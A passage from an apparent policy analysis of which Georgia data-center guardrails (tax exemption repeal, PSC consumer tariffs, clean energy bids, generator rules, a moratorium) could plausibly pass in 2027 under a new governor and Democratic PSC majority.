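The promised order on tax incentives may be weaker than it sounds. The governor can probably stop state agencies from offering discretionary grants to data centers, but the sales tax exemption is set by statute. Bottoms could tell the revenue commissioner to stop issuing exemption certificates, but a company that met the legal requirements could sue for one. Georgia law lets a governor suspend the collection of a tax, as Kemp did with the fuel tax, but Bottoms would be collecting a tax that the legislature had waived.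 The order would most clearly affect companies still choosing a site, which would have to plan for the possibility of paying full tax.

### Which guardrails could pass in 2027

The legislature convenes on January 11 and usually adjourns around the start of April. The table gives the most plausible result for each guardrail by the end of the year, based on the votes and powers each body will have.

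| Guardrail | What could plausibly happen in 2027 | What would probably remain undone |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A law requiring data centers to report power and water use; PSC rules that open more contract terms | A complete ban on local non-disclosure agreements |
| Enforceability | Repayment terms in new incentive deals that the state signs | Penalties in existing local agreements |
| Consumer protections | A standard PSC tariff for large loads and public votes on the largest contracts | Equal protection for customers of cooperatives and city utilities |
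| Maximize clean energy | A PSC preference for batteries and renewables in the next round of bids; a program for flexible demand | Replacement of gas plants already under construction |
| Air protection | A state study of existing generators and the start of work on stricter rules | Batteries as the normal form of backup power |
| End tax breaks for Big Tech | An end to the exemption for new projects | Repeal for companies that already hold certificates |
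| Georgians are put first | Job penalties in some new local deals | The $1 million per megawatt minimum and the rule on contractors |

Consumer protection has the best chance, because the PSC's Democratic majority can act on its own. Soon after January, the commissioners could require a public tariff and insist on voting on large contracts, without waiting for the 2028 rate case.

The PSC will also decide the winners of Georgia Power's next round of bids, due in mid-2027. The commissioners could reject gas plants in that round, but they would need enough other bids to meet demand on winter mornings.

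A study of diesel generators is probably the quickest item on the list. It would not need a new law, because the Environmental Protection Division already has the permits and can ask for the operating logs. Stricter generator rules would take longer, because members of the board that adopts them serve staggered terms and Bottoms could not replace all of Kemp's appointees at once.

Ending the tax exemption is the most likely of the major changes that require legislation. The Senate has already passed a version for new projects, and the state will soon replace a governor who might veto such a bill with one who wants to sign it. The proposal could still fail over how to use the revenue, since Senate Republicans wanted it to fund an income tax cut and Bottoms has promised more spending on public services.

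A reporting law could also attract votes from both parties. Jackson wanted transparency agreements and Clark wants communities to have information early, so neither could easily object to the principle. A ban on non-disclosure agreements would be harder to pass, because development authorities see secrecy as part of recruiting companies.

The payment per megawatt is the least likely item to pass. It would burden small projects most, invite a constitutional challenge, and give Republicans who want to attract business a simple reason to vote no. It could prolong the chapter's moratorium long after the other items had passed.

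The moratorium would face the same Senate, and the chapter's version offers Republicans little they have said they want. A narrower moratorium might have a better chance. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has imposed requirements that effectively block new projects facing local opposition, Bluestein reported. A Georgia bill could similarly pause only the largest campuses, and only where the county had neither adopted its own data center rules nor voted to accept the project. That would fit Republicans' preference for local control, though a county that wanted a campus could still approve one before the state adopted any of the guardrails.
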